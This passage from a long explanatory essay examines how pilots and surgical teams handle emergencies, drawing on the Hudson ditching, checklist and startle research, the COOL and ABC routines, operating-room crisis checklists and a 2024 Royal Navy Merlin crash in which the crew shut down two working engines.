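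The operator explained that the pilots were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also described the system as all-or-nothing, so they could not use it for the descent and fly the rest themselves. Given this uncertainty, and a real chance that their thinking would suffer if the oxygen supply also failed, the two qualified pilots had good reason to rely on the system rather than their own flying. They gave up little, because they could disconnect it at any moment, which nobody can do with an open parachute. One successful landing is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and this explanation comes from the company that employed the pilots. The false announcement of incapacitation did no harm here, but it misled controllers about who was in charge.

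Autoland needs engine power, so it cannot replace the parachute. 50 Sky Shades' *Cirrus delivers strong 2025 performance* (2026) reports that Cirrus now sells an aircraft with both, the SR Series G7+. Under the older briefing, a passenger whose pilot had collapsed would press a button to level the wings, try to revive the pilot and then follow the instructions for the parachute. A passenger in the new aircraft should press the Autoland button if the engine is running and pull the parachute handle if it has stopped. Each fallback is still a single action, but with two of them the passenger must first check whether the engine is running.

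## US Airways Flight 1549 and the checklist that was too long

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of Canada geese soon after take-off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The aircraft had no parachute and no button that would land it automatically. Three and a half minutes after hitting the birds, the crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. This is probably the best-known case of pilots succeeding in an emergency that their written procedure did not fit.

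### From the bird strike to the river

The table lists the main events from the NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). Times count from the bird strike.

| Seconds | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,818 ft | Geese enter both engines |
| 8 to 12 | Still climbing | The captain switches on the engine ignition, starts the auxiliary power unit and takes over the flying |
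| 17 to 22 | About 3,060 ft, the highest point | He calls for the checklist and tells the controller he is turning back to LaGuardia |
| 39 | Between 3,060 and 1,650 ft | The first officer begins reading the checklist |
| 54 | About 1,650 ft | The controller offers a runway at LaGuardia; the captain declines and mentions the Hudson |
| 95 | Between 1,650 and 1,200 ft | The captain asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
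| 120 | About 1,000 ft | He tells the passengers to brace |
| 134 | Between 1,000 and 270 ft | He tells the controller he cannot reach Teterboro |
| 153 | About 270 ft | The first officer reports that the engines have not restarted, and the captain calls for flaps |
| 212 | 0 | The aircraft touches the water at 125 knots |

The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, first chose the conventional plan of returning to the airport he had just left, but abandoned it about half a minute after announcing it. While he flew, talked to the controller and looked for somewhere to land, the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, tried to restart the engines.

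### Three pages written for 20,000 feet

Skiles was reading the airline's three-page Engine Dual Failure checklist, which had three parts. Part 1 covered restarting the engines, Part 2 gave the speeds to fly once the crew knew whether a restart was possible, and Part 3 covered a forced landing on the ground or on water.

Airbus had written the procedure for a failure above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude. The company told investigators that it had not considered a version for low altitude. At the average rate of descent printed in the checklist, 1,600 feet per minute, an aircraft takes over 12 minutes to come down from 20,000 feet.

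Part 1 had 15 steps and three waits of 30 seconds each. The waits alone would have taken 90 of the 173 seconds that remained when Skiles began to read. An early step called for 300 knots, so that the airflow would spin the engines fast enough to restart them. The aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the bird strike, and the crew could have gained more speed only by diving, which they were too low to do. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a page of lessons from the accident, the pilots got through nine of the 15 steps. They never reached Part 2 or the instructions for landing on water in Part 3.

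The restart could not have worked. Fuel was still burning in both engines, but the geese had broken internal parts that no pilot could repair from the cockpit. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds on the attempt. During it he switched off the left engine, which was still turning, and its core slowed from 83 to 39 per cent of full speed before he switched it on again. This probably made little difference, since that engine could not have kept them in the air. But the crew could not know that, because no commercial engine had a way to show pilots what kind of damage it had suffered. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose a complex engine fault under such time pressure. Without a diagnosis, the crew could not tell that they should skip the restart and move on to the landing.

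The checklist was long partly because Airbus had tried to make it easier to use. Crews in earlier accidents had found it hard to jump from one procedure to another, so in 2005 Airbus merged the steps for landing on water into the engine checklist. Pilots then had only one document to find, but the part Sullenberger and Skiles most needed was at the end. The merged version also left out the step in the separate ditching checklist for silencing the ground-proximity alarm. On Flight 1549, that alarm and its related functions sounded 15 times and blocked the spoken warning that the aircraft was flying too slowly.

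Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity and compressed air, ten seconds after the bird strike. This was the eleventh step in Part 1 of the checklist, and the crew never got that far in working through it. Starting the unit secured the electrical supply and kept the flight computers in their normal mode, in which they stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft. The NTSB concluded that starting it improved the outcome, and that a crew following the printed order would not have done so.

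### Could they have reached a runway?

In April 2009, investigators recreated the conditions of the flight in an Airbus engineering simulator and had pilots try to reach an airport instead after losing thrust. They discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or simulator faults.

| Destination | Usable runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
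| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |

In all eight successful runs, the pilot turned towards the airport immediately. These pilots knew what was about to happen and where they were going, whereas Sullenberger and Skiles had to recognize that both engines had failed and then decide what to do. To allow for this, the investigators had one pilot wait 35 seconds before returning to runway 13, and that attempt failed.

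A single delayed run is weak evidence that a return was impossible. The runs with an immediate turn are more informative, because even with that unrealistic advantage pilots reached a runway only 53 per cent of the time. A failed attempt would probably have ended among the buildings of a densely populated city. As an illustration, we can score the harm of a runway landing as 0, a crash in the city as 100, and a successful river landing as 10, for the lost aircraft and the injuries. If a failed river landing also scores 100, the river is the better choice unless its chance of failure exceeds about 41 per cent. A realistic delay would lower the chance of reaching a runway and so raise that threshold.

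Sullenberger reasoned in much the same way. He told investigators that turning back would have been "an irrevocable choice", because if he fell short he would have had nowhere else to land. The river was the only other place he could see that was long, wide and smooth enough to land on. The NTSB agreed that landing there gave the people on board the best chance of surviving.

### How much of it was improvised?

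The argument for judgement is strongest here. No checklist listed the Hudson as a place to land, and the crew's training had not prepared them to look for a place like it. The airline's simulator exercise for a double engine failure began at 25,000 feet and ended when the trainees had restarted one engine, usually at 8,000 to 10,000 feet. Since one engine always restarted, nobody practised landing without engine power. Pilots learned about ditching from a slide presentation that assumed at least one engine was running. Neither Airbus nor the airline had planned for this emergency, so the crew had to recognise that the procedure did not fit, use what they could of it and work out the rest themselves.

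Even so, much of what they did was routine. Sullenberger switched on the ignition, the first item on the checklist, from memory. He credited his training in three general priorities, which were to keep control of the aircraft, manage the situation and land as soon as possible. The airline had also drilled its pilots in dividing up the work, so the two could do it with few words even though they had first flown together on that four-day trip. Skiles had just finished his A320 training and remembered that a double engine failure was one of six emergencies listed on the back cover of the handbook. He had the checklist out by the time Sullenberger asked for it.

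Procedure partly covered even the choice of the river. The fourth step in Part 1 was to determine the most appropriate place for a forced landing or ditching. Airbus could not know where the next double engine failure would happen, so it left that decision to the pilots. Sullenberger had 19,663 hours of flying experience, nearly a quarter of them in the A320. He considered three landing places and ruled out two, rather than matching the scene to a familiar type as most of Klein's fire officers did. He could choose without knowing what was wrong with the engines, so the river served as a fallback, though one he had to find for himself.

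Sullenberger judged his speed less reliably. He believed he had held the best gliding speed until he lowered the flaps, and had then kept a safe margin above the stall. The flight data recorder showed that he was slower than the best gliding speed for most of the descent. Over the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed the pilot is normally allowed to select. He later said that his attention had narrowed to the flight path. The low speed made it harder to raise the nose and soften the landing, and the aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second. Airbus had assumed 3.5 feet per second when it showed regulators that the aircraft could survive a ditching. The impact broke open the rear fuselage, and the two rear life rafts were unusable.

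It would be unfair to blame the captain for all of this. Investigators also had pilots try to land on the river in the simulator at the shallow angle Airbus had assumed. Only one of 12 usable runs achieved it, and that one was flown by an Airbus test pilot using a special technique. The others came down at angles similar to Sullenberger's or somewhat shallower. Part 3 of the checklist therefore described a landing that most pilots could not have made without engines, even with time to read it.

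As with Autoland's first emergency landing, one success is very weak evidence about the failure rate. Even if four in five landings like this one ended in disaster, one crew in five would still bring everyone home, and the public would remember that crew. The NTSB attributed most of the success to lucky circumstances, including calm water, good visibility and a very experienced crew. The aircraft also happened to have slides that doubled as life rafts, which the flight was not required to carry. The river was about 5°C, cold enough to disable a swimmer within minutes, but the first ferry arrived in under three minutes.

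### What 107 incident reports add

We need to look at many emergencies, not just famous ones, to learn whether crews usually do well when no procedure fits. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) drew on 107 reports that people in aviation had sent to a confidential American reporting system. The researchers called an emergency "textbook" if it generally involved a single fault, crews practised it often in the simulator, and a good checklist existed for it.

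| | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook emergencies | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Other emergencies | 6 | 79 | 85 |

Crews handled 86 per cent of the textbook emergencies well, but only 7 per cent of the non-textbook ones. These figures, both of which the NTSB quoted in its report on Flight 1549, seem to be strong evidence against leaving experts to improvise.

Burian and her colleagues were more careful, warning in an endnote that the reports are voluntary and that people usually file them when something has gone badly, so the numbers don't measure how often crews succeed. A crew that solves an unfamiliar problem may see no reason to file a report. This probably makes both percentages too low, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them. The odds of good handling were about 83 times higher in the textbook cases. Reporting habits alone could produce that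 difference only if pilots were far more willing to report a textbook success than an unusual one.

The definitions are a bigger problem because they build part of the gap into the table. An emergency without a good checklist could not count as textbook. The researchers also classed a case as not handled well if there was a problem with the crew's materials, even if the pilots did nothing wrong. A poor checklist could therefore put a case in both the "other" row and the "not handled well" column. Textbook emergencies are also simpler, since they usually involve one fault instead of several. The table supports the modest claim that crews cope well with single faults they have rehearsed. It cannot separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of practice and an easier problem. That takes a controlled trial, such as the one researchers later ran with surgical teams.

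### What checklist writers expect

The 79 troubled cases raise the question of why written procedures so often fail to help. To answer it, Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* drew on interviews with more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies, observations of a similar number of pilots in simulators, accident reports, and the checklists of over 30 manufacturers and airlines. She concluded that designers' expectations about how a checklist will be used are often wrong.

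Crews have to choose the right checklist and then find it in the handbook. Pilots in simulators often responded to a low oil pressure warning by opening the checklist for low oil pressure, when the pressure was low because the engine had stopped. In 1980 the crew of a Saudi Arabian Airlines flight spent several minutes searching the "Abnormal" section of the handbook for a cargo fire checklist that was in the "Emergency" section, and all 301 people on board died. Burian suggests listing such a checklist in every place where a frightened pilot might look.

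Designers also expect crews to have enough time. Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists used on Swissair Flight 111 in 1998 could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed a strange smell. When an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 in 1988, the crew completed all or much of 17 checklists in 13 minutes, largely from memory. They landed safely, but a crew less familiar with those procedures might not have.

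Memory is unreliable, though. Burian cites a study in which pilots made numerous mistakes recalling memory items even when they were under no stress. A few airlines have responded by printing those steps on a card within easy reach. Pilots have also struggled with arithmetic. One handbook had them multiply the normal landing distance by a figure between 1.1 and 1.725, depending on what had failed, and several crews had trouble with the calculation in the simulator. Some instructors told them to double the normal distance instead. Doubling always overestimates the distance needed, so it may send a crew to a more distant airport than necessary, but a tired person can do it without a mistake.

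A checklist can also be too short to include reminders that the crew may need later. Burian and colleagues point out that a hydraulic fault during the cruise may affect the flaps, brakes and steering an hour later, and that a busy crew can easily forget this unless the checklist reminds them. Every reminder makes the list longer, and the researchers found no guidance on how designers should balance reminders against length.

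### Qantas Flight 32

A long procedure can greatly help a crew that has time to read it. On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments damaged wiring, fuel and hydraulic systems in the wing, and the aircraft's monitoring system displayed a long series of failure messages, many with a procedure attached. The five pilots in the cockpit spent about 50 minutes working through them.

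They could do this because the aircraft had three engines left and responded to the controls, which let them hold their height within reach of Singapore while they read. They also had time to use their judgement, and decided against fuel transfers prescribed in some of the messages because they doubted that the damaged fuel system was sound. They landed back at Singapore nearly two hours after take-off, and nobody was hurt.

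The Qantas crew had far more faults to deal with than Sullenberger and Skiles, and far more instructions to read. But they lost little height while reading, whereas the crew of Flight 1549 lost height with every line of the checklist they read and could not regain it.

### The checklist the investigators asked for

The NTSB concluded that the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for a double engine failure at low altitude. It asked the FAA and its European counterpart to require manufacturers of turbine-powered aircraft to develop one, and asked the FAA to require operators to adopt it and train pilots for such a failure. It also asked for checklist design guidelines covering the order of critical steps, such as starting the auxiliary power unit, and the time a crew would need to complete them.

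At the public hearing, a NASA representative suggested putting "gates" in long checklists. A gate might send a crew below 3,000 feet straight to step 27. The height bands in the Cirrus parachute guide work in much the same way. A separate low-altitude checklist would be shorter, but a crew would first have to remember that it existed and choose it over the other one, which is where Burian saw pilots make mistakes.

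A checklist for losing both engines near the ground could have listed starting the auxiliary power unit, setting the flaps, watching the speed and silencing the ground alarm, because these steps would be much the same in any such failure. It could not have included Sullenberger's decision to land on the Hudson, but it would have left the pilots more attention for choosing where to land, which only they could do.

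The regulators did not act on the proposal. *Safety recommendations unfulfilled 7 years after 'Miracle on the Hudson'* (MPR News, 2016) reported an Associated Press review of the board's records, which found that regulators had completed six of the 35 recommendations from the accident. The NTSB had closed 14 and judged the response to them unacceptable, including those on checklists and training for a double engine failure at low altitude. Tom Haueter, who led the board's major accident investigations at the time of the crash, recalled that the FAA had been upset to receive any recommendations because it regarded the flight as a success story. The NTSB's judgments concern what regulators required, and manufacturers and airlines were free to go further. At least one airline told investigators that it had begun reviewing its procedures after the accident. The FAA's lessons page now describes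 the checklist as long, complicated and not designed for an emergency at low altitude.

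## Simulator trials with startled pilots and surgical teams

An experiment can begin to separate the effect of a checklist from those of practice and an easier problem. Researchers give comparable people the same emergency and change how it arrives or what help they have. They have done this with airline pilots and surgical teams, all in simulators. The trials with pilots had about two dozen participants each, so they show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

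### The same emergency, rehearsed and unexpected

In 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a trial of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. The pilots faced three emergencies that airlines rehearse regularly: a stall (the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift), wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure. They faced these emergencies both as they knew them from training and in circumstances they had not rehearsed.

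All 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions. In the unfamiliar versions, they reacted more slowly and carried out the procedures less correctly. They often struggled or made critical errors, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

Lack of skill cannot explain the difference, because the pilots had shown that they knew the right responses. Geven attributed it to drills that give pilots practice in responding to an emergency but not in recognising one. A trainee in an ordinary drill knows which failure is coming and roughly when, so noticing it, diagnosing it and choosing a response take almost no time. A good result in such a drill is therefore a poor guide to how much of the time budget a real emergency would use.

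A stall can be hard to recognize even when the warning is clear. Many airliners warn of one by shaking the control column, and pilots learn to respond by lowering the nose. In 2009 the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled back on the controls instead, and the aircraft crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes the pull as an instinctive reaction to a startling event.

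In Casner's unfamiliar versions, the pilots weren't expecting the event, and it also looked different from the one they had practised. The trial therefore doesn't show how much of the deterioration came from surprise and how much from the event being harder to recognise. The remedy for an airline is much the same in either case. Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise.

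### How much startle slows a pilot

Startle has a physical component that knowledge cannot remove. Citing earlier studies, Diarra and colleagues report that startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and that it can impair information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. A startled pilot who has only 15 seconds to respond may therefore move clumsily for most of that time and have trouble thinking throughout.

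A more recent experiment gives a smaller estimate. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight short flights in a moving simulator. Two flights were normal. The others included a lightning strike, a blank instrument display and cargo that broke loose. While flying, the pilots listened to spoken numbers and clicked a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Their speed at this task showed how much mental capacity they had to spare. After each flight, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been on scales from 1 to 5.

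Answers were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on the startle scale, or about a fifth of a second across the whole scale, after the researchers adjusted for differences between pilots and between flights. The engine failure had a larger effect, slowing answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off and cutting the share of correct answers by about 26 percentage points. The slowing soon passed after the lightning strike and the display failure, neither of which required the pilot to do anything, but it lasted for all 28 seconds measured when pilots had to struggle with the controls.

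Surprise had no detectable effect separate from that of startle. Answers were slower on the more surprising flights, but those flights were also more startling, and the puzzles may have been too easy to occupy anyone for long. Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less.

The fifth of a second matters because the clicking task measures spare capacity, which a pilot needs to remember a procedure while flying. The same delay in moving the controls would not matter much. The simulator posed no real danger, so startle is probably stronger in real flight. However, the pilots rated their startle after the simulated flight, and those who had just struggled may have remembered being more startled than they were.

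### COOL, a four-step routine

Airlines already teach decision-making routines such as FOR-DEC and DODAR, but these start with a diagnosis, which startled people do badly. Several groups have therefore proposed short routines to settle the pilot first. In a study for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, 40 pilots from the Dutch airline KLM tried one. The pilots liked it, but their task was to carry out the routine properly, so the study could not show whether it improved their decisions.

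Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, set out to test that. Their routine, COOL, has four steps:

- Calm down: take a deep breath, sit up, and relax the shoulders and hands.
- Observe: call out pitch, speed, bank angle, height and rate of climb, and say what the aircraft is doing.
- Outline: work out what is wrong or, failing that, describe how the aircraft is misbehaving.
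- Lead: make a plan and carry it out.

Twenty-four Dutch airline pilots took part. Twelve learned COOL in a ten-minute briefing and practised it in five training flights, while the other twelve flew the same flights without it. The researchers assigned pilots at random but intervened four times to keep the groups similar. Each pilot flew alone in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type none of them had much experience with, so that knowledge of a particular airliner would not decide the result.

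Four test flights followed. In one, the flap on the left wing failed to extend, which rolled the aircraft to one side. In another, cargo slid towards the tail just after take-off and forced the nose up violently. In the third, a bird strike set off a false stall warning. In the fourth, the airspeed reading fell steadily below the true speed. The researchers scored 14 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into immediate flying, diagnosis and decisions.

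| | Taught COOL | Not taught COOL |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate flying, median score** | **60%** | **80%** |
| Stopped the roll in time after the flap failure | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Kept a safe speed after the flap failure | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Got the nose back down within 10 seconds of the cargo shift, if it had risen too far | 4 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
| **Diagnosis, mean score** | **50%** | **50%** |
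| **Decisions, mean score** | **59.6%** | **34.4%** |
| Avoided full flap after the flap failure | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Flew higher for safety after the cargo shift | 5 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

Trained pilots made better decisions but did not understand the fault any better. The same number of pilots in each group met each of the four diagnosis criteria, and no pilot in either group worked out that the cargo had moved. A pilot who has noticed that the nose keeps rising can still climb for a safety margin and leave the flaps alone without knowing why it rises. One pilot in the untrained group selected full flap after the cargo shift and lost control, and the researchers had to stop the flight. The results are good evidence that people can choose sensibly without a diagnosis if they look carefully at what the machine is doing.

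However, the gain may not have been widespread. The paper gives both groups the same median score for decisions, 40 per cent, which would mean that about half the trained pilots did no better than a typical untrained one. It also gives a median score for diagnosis that is impossible with four yes-or-no criteria, so one or both of these medians may be misprints.

### Why a short routine costs attention

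The worse flying is harder to explain, because the researchers had told the trained pilots that keeping control of the aircraft always came first. The pilots agreed, and said they had also learned this in their own training. In the cargo flight, ten of the twelve let the nose rise too far. Of the eight whose recordings survive, five began the "observe" step before they had recovered the aircraft. One took a deep breath and read out his pitch, bank, height and rate of climb while the aircraft was stalling.

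If each reading takes one second to call out, five readings use half of the ten seconds that the researchers allowed for recovery. The calls also spread the pilot's attention across several instruments when only the pitch matters. And the pilot has to remember which step comes next while the emergency is already taking up working memory.

COOL's lack of a clear trigger adds to the problem. The procedure is simple in two senses, since it has four steps and few branches, but it starts only once the aircraft is under control, and the pilot has to judge when that is. Someone who has just learned a routine for startling events will tend to start it when the event happens. A Cirrus pilot, by contrast, can tell from the altimeter when the parachute becomes usable.

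Starting COOL too early doesn't explain all the trained pilots' difficulties. Four of them let the aircraft roll too far after the flap failure, and in the two usable recordings neither pilot had begun to observe before recovering. Keeping the routine in mind may have slowed them, or the difference may partly be chance in so small a group. The experiment probably also made early starts more likely, because the pilots knew that the researchers were testing COOL, had practised it minutes earlier and had a note of its steps attached to the control column. An airline pilot who had learned it a year earlier would be less likely to start too soon but more likely to forget it.

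### A shorter routine and its use in service

The pilots in the trial suggested calling out fewer readings and dropping the last two steps. The same research group then cut the routine to three steps, with flying first, and called it ABC. In *Easy as ABC*, Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023) describe the steps as "aviate" (stabilise the flight path), "breathe" and "check" (look at the instruments without having to read them out). They taught ABC to 13 airline pilots and compared them with 12 who had not learned it, again using the flap and cargo failures.

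The trained pilots did not differ significantly from the others in mental effort, stress or performance. After the cargo shift, 2 of the 13 trained pilots selected the hazardous full flap setting, compared with 5 of the 12 others. After the flap failure, the figures were 6 of 11 and 5 of 12. With so few pilots, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It measured performance only by the choice of flap setting, so it did not test whether putting "aviate" first prevents the slow recoveries seen with COOL.

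Pilots rated ABC more useful than COOL, giving it 7.0 out of 10 after the cargo shift, compared with 5.2 for COOL. This comparison is weak because different pilots had rated COOL in an earlier experiment, on a five-point scale, and the paper does not explain how the researchers converted the scores. High ratings can also accompany poor performance, since the pilots who learned COOL rated it highly but flew worse in the first seconds.

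Pilots who learn such a routine may not use it in a real emergency. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed pilots at a large European airline that has taught a "reset" method since 2017. The pilot announces a reset, presses back into the seat, breathes slowly, tenses and relaxes the muscles, and checks on the other pilot. Of the 239 who replied, 217 had been startled or surprised in service, and only 85 of those (39 per cent) had used the method. Most of the 85 had taken the deep breath and checked on their colleague but left out other steps.

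Of the 85 pilots who had used the method, 71 called it moderately or very useful, although about one in ten said it had made things such as stress and decision-making worse. One reason pilots gave for not using it was the urge to act quickly. Pilots thought it most useful after a lightning strike or a failure without a clear cause, and some found it hard to fit into an emergency landing or the recovery of an aircraft that had gone out of control. Vlaskamp and colleagues use the term "startle paradox" to describe how the method is hardest to use in the situations where it would help most.

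About 7 per cent of the airline's pilots answered the survey, and those with an opinion about the method were presumably more likely to respond. Pilots also reported their own performance as they believed it to be. Even so, the 61 per cent figure for non-use is probably not an overestimate, because pilots who had forgotten the method had little reason to fill in the questionnaire.

Breathing exercises may work better before an emergency than during one. In *Effects of relaxing breathing paired with cardiac biofeedback on performance and relaxation*, a small randomised trial from 2022, doctors in specialist training who did a short session of relaxing breathing before a simulated medical crisis were less stressed and performed better than a control group. The trial does not show how much breathing exercises help once a patient is already collapsing, but doing them beforehand takes no time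 away from the emergency response.

### Crisis checklists in the operating room

Surgical teams are in much the same position as airline crews. In a large hospital, cardiac arrest and massive bleeding during surgery are common, but any one nurse or anaesthetist may rarely see them. When one happens, there are usually several people in the room and a few minutes to act.

Alexander Arriaga, Atul Gawande and their colleagues tested crisis checklists in a randomised trial, published in 2013, with 17 operating-room teams from one teaching hospital and two community hospitals in the Boston area. According to Medical Xpress (2013), the teams worked in a simulated operating room, and each consisted of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, with someone else playing the surgeon. The teams went through 106 crises in total. Each team had written checklists for half of its crises and worked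 from memory in the other half, so it served as its own comparison.

The teams missed 23 per cent of the critical steps when working from memory and 6 per cent when using checklists. After adjustment for the hospital, the type of crisis, practice and tiredness, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). All 17 teams did better with the checklists.

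These percentages understate the difference for a patient who needs all the steps. Malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to certain anaesthetics, had seven critical steps in the trial, including stopping the anaesthetic, cooling the patient and giving the drug dantrolene. If a team has a 23 per cent chance of missing each step, independently of the others, it completes all seven about 16 per cent of the time. If the chance is 6 per cent, it completes them about 65 per cent of the time. Real omissions are not independent, since a team that has misunderstood the crisis will miss several steps together, but the calculation shows how small lapses add up in a long procedure. Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management* reports that the teams with checklists completed all seven.

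The researchers counted how many recommended steps each team performed, and a team holding a list of those steps will naturally perform more of them. This is a less serious flaw because the steps came from evidence about what keeps patients alive, but the trial does not show how many lives the checklists would save. The researchers also could not hide from a team whether it had a checklist, and knowing that may have changed how hard people tried.

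Gawande compared the result with his group's earlier finding that a routine checklist before surgery substantially reduces major complications. That finding came from real patients, but staff read a routine checklist calmly, before anything has gone wrong. In a crisis, somebody has to think of the checklist and have it within reach. In the trial, 97 per cent of participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient. But most of the startled pilots in the airline survey had learned a method they approved of and then not used it, so enthusiasm in a simulator is a poor guide to what staff will do in a real emergency.

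### What to memorise and what to read

The surgical trial also measured how reliable memory is. Operating-room staff who knew they were in a simulation still left out nearly a quarter of the critical steps when they had nothing to read. Burian noted that pilots also get memory items wrong, even when they are under no stress. Casner's pilots, however, responded perfectly from memory as long as they knew what was coming.

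Memory therefore seems dependable for a few well-practised actions that follow a familiar sign, and much less so for a list. This supports keeping memory items few and reserving them for actions that cannot wait. Even then, memory may not always be faster. Relias Media reports that teams working from memory took over 90 seconds to begin chest compressions on a patient in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that pumps no blood. Chest compressions are among the best-known and most urgent actions in medicine, and someone reading from a card could have prompted the team to start them sooner.

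Reading a checklist is a bigger problem when there is less time to act. On Flight 1549, the first officer began to read the checklist 39 seconds after the bird strike. In a crisis that allows five minutes, that delay uses 13 per cent of the time. In the simulated cargo shift, the nose had to come down within ten seconds, so he would have started reading about half a minute too late.

Each pilot in the COOL trial flew alone, so calling out readings competed with flying. Some of the pilots suggested that in a two-person crew, only the pilot who isn't flying should call them out. Surgical teams already have enough people for one to read aloud while others give drugs or chest compressions. However, the surgical trial compared using checklists with working from memory. It did not compare teams with and without a reader, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from reading aloud.

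COOL and the crisis checklists also differ in content. COOL helps a pilot think but contains no information about flaps or cargo, which may be why diagnosis did not improve. A checklist for malignant hyperthermia names the drug to give, which the team may have forgotten, but it helps only once someone at least suspects the condition. If the team chooses the wrong checklist, it will carry out the wrong steps more thoroughly than it would have without one.

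The airline in the survey tries to combine these methods in a fixed order. Its pilots first protect themselves, for instance with an oxygen mask, and get the flight path under control. Then they reset, call out what they see and identify the failure. They turn to the memory items and checklists only after that. Most of this order fits the trial evidence, since flying comes before the routine and reading comes last. The airline put the pause before the memory items to prevent rushed, incorrect actions, but those items are on the list because they were judged too urgent to wait. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the action. Pausing before shutting down an engine may give a pilot time to discover that it is the wrong one, while there is no benefit in delaying an oxygen mask.

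## The 2024 Merlin helicopter accident: two working engines shut down

A pause before shutting down an engine would probably have saved a Royal Navy helicopter on the night of 4 September 2024. The Merlin Mk4, a three-engine transport helicopter, was over the English Channel for practice landings on the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth when one engine began producing too much power. The crew concluded that the other two had failed and switched them off. The helicopter hit the sea about three minutes after the first fault. Lieutenant Rhodri Leyshon, who was at the controls, died. The aircraft commander and an aircrewman escaped.

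The Defence Safety Authority (DSA), which investigates serious accidents in the British armed forces, published a 152-page inquiry report in September 2026. The inquiry traced the accident to a broken part, misleading warnings and a diagnosis that nobody checked.

### How a correct response gave a misleading picture

When a rubber diaphragm in the high-pressure fuel pump of engine 2 broke, the engine produced more power than the controls commanded.

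A helicopter's engines all turn the same rotor through a shared gearbox, and the rotor has to stay close to a fixed speed. Automatic controls therefore adjust the engines until their combined power matches what the rotor needs. When engine 2 supplied too much power, the controls reduced the power of engines 1 and 3. This was correct, because the rotor would otherwise have turned too fast, which can damage it and the gearbox. But the crew then saw two engines at low power and one at high power, roughly what they would have seen if two engines had failed and the third was making up for them.

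The two situations can look very similar. As an invented example, suppose the rotor needs 150 units of power and each engine can produce at most 120.

| | Engine 1 | Engine 2 | Engine 3 | Total | Rotor speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | Steady |
| Engine 2 produces too much | 15 | 120 | 15 | 150 | Steady |
| Engines 1 and 3 fail | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 | Falling |

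The engine readings in the last two rows differ only slightly, so rotor speed is the clearer clue. It holds steady when engine 2 runs away, because the three engines together still supply the power the rotor needs, and drops after a real double failure. But if the helicopter is light, or flying at a speed that takes less power, one engine may be enough to keep the rotor speed steady even after a double failure. The pilot would then have to demand more power and see whether engines 1 and 3 responded, which is a lot to expect at night over the sea.

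The warnings made the diagnosis harder. UKNIP's *Royal Navy pilot killed after helicopter crew mistakenly switched off two working* reports that the warnings led the crew to believe engines 1 and 3 had failed. LBC's *Royal Navy pilot, 31, died in helicopter crash after commander 'accidentally turned* adds that the crew had no indication of which engine was at fault. Both reports could be true if the warnings responded to low power in the healthy engines and nothing drew attention to the high power in engine 2. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault, and on the Merlin it also made two healthy engines look faulty.

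### From the first fault to the sea

| Time from the first fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The diaphragm breaks, engine 2 produces too much power, and the controls cut engines 1 and 3 |
| Roughly the first minute | Leyshon says three times within 21 seconds that they are flying on one engine; the commander sends a Mayday call reporting a double engine failure; the crew begin turning towards the ship |
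| 70 seconds | The commander first mentions shutting down engines 1 and 3 |
| After 70 seconds | The switches for engines 1 and 3 go to OFF; engine 2 reaches its speed limit and shuts itself down; attempts to restart the engines fail |
| About 3 minutes | The helicopter hits the sea at about 62 knots, descending at almost 2,000 feet per minute |

The crew first planned a running landing, in which a helicopter touches down while still moving forward, because hovering takes more power than flying forward slowly. The investigators concluded that this would "almost certainly" have succeeded.

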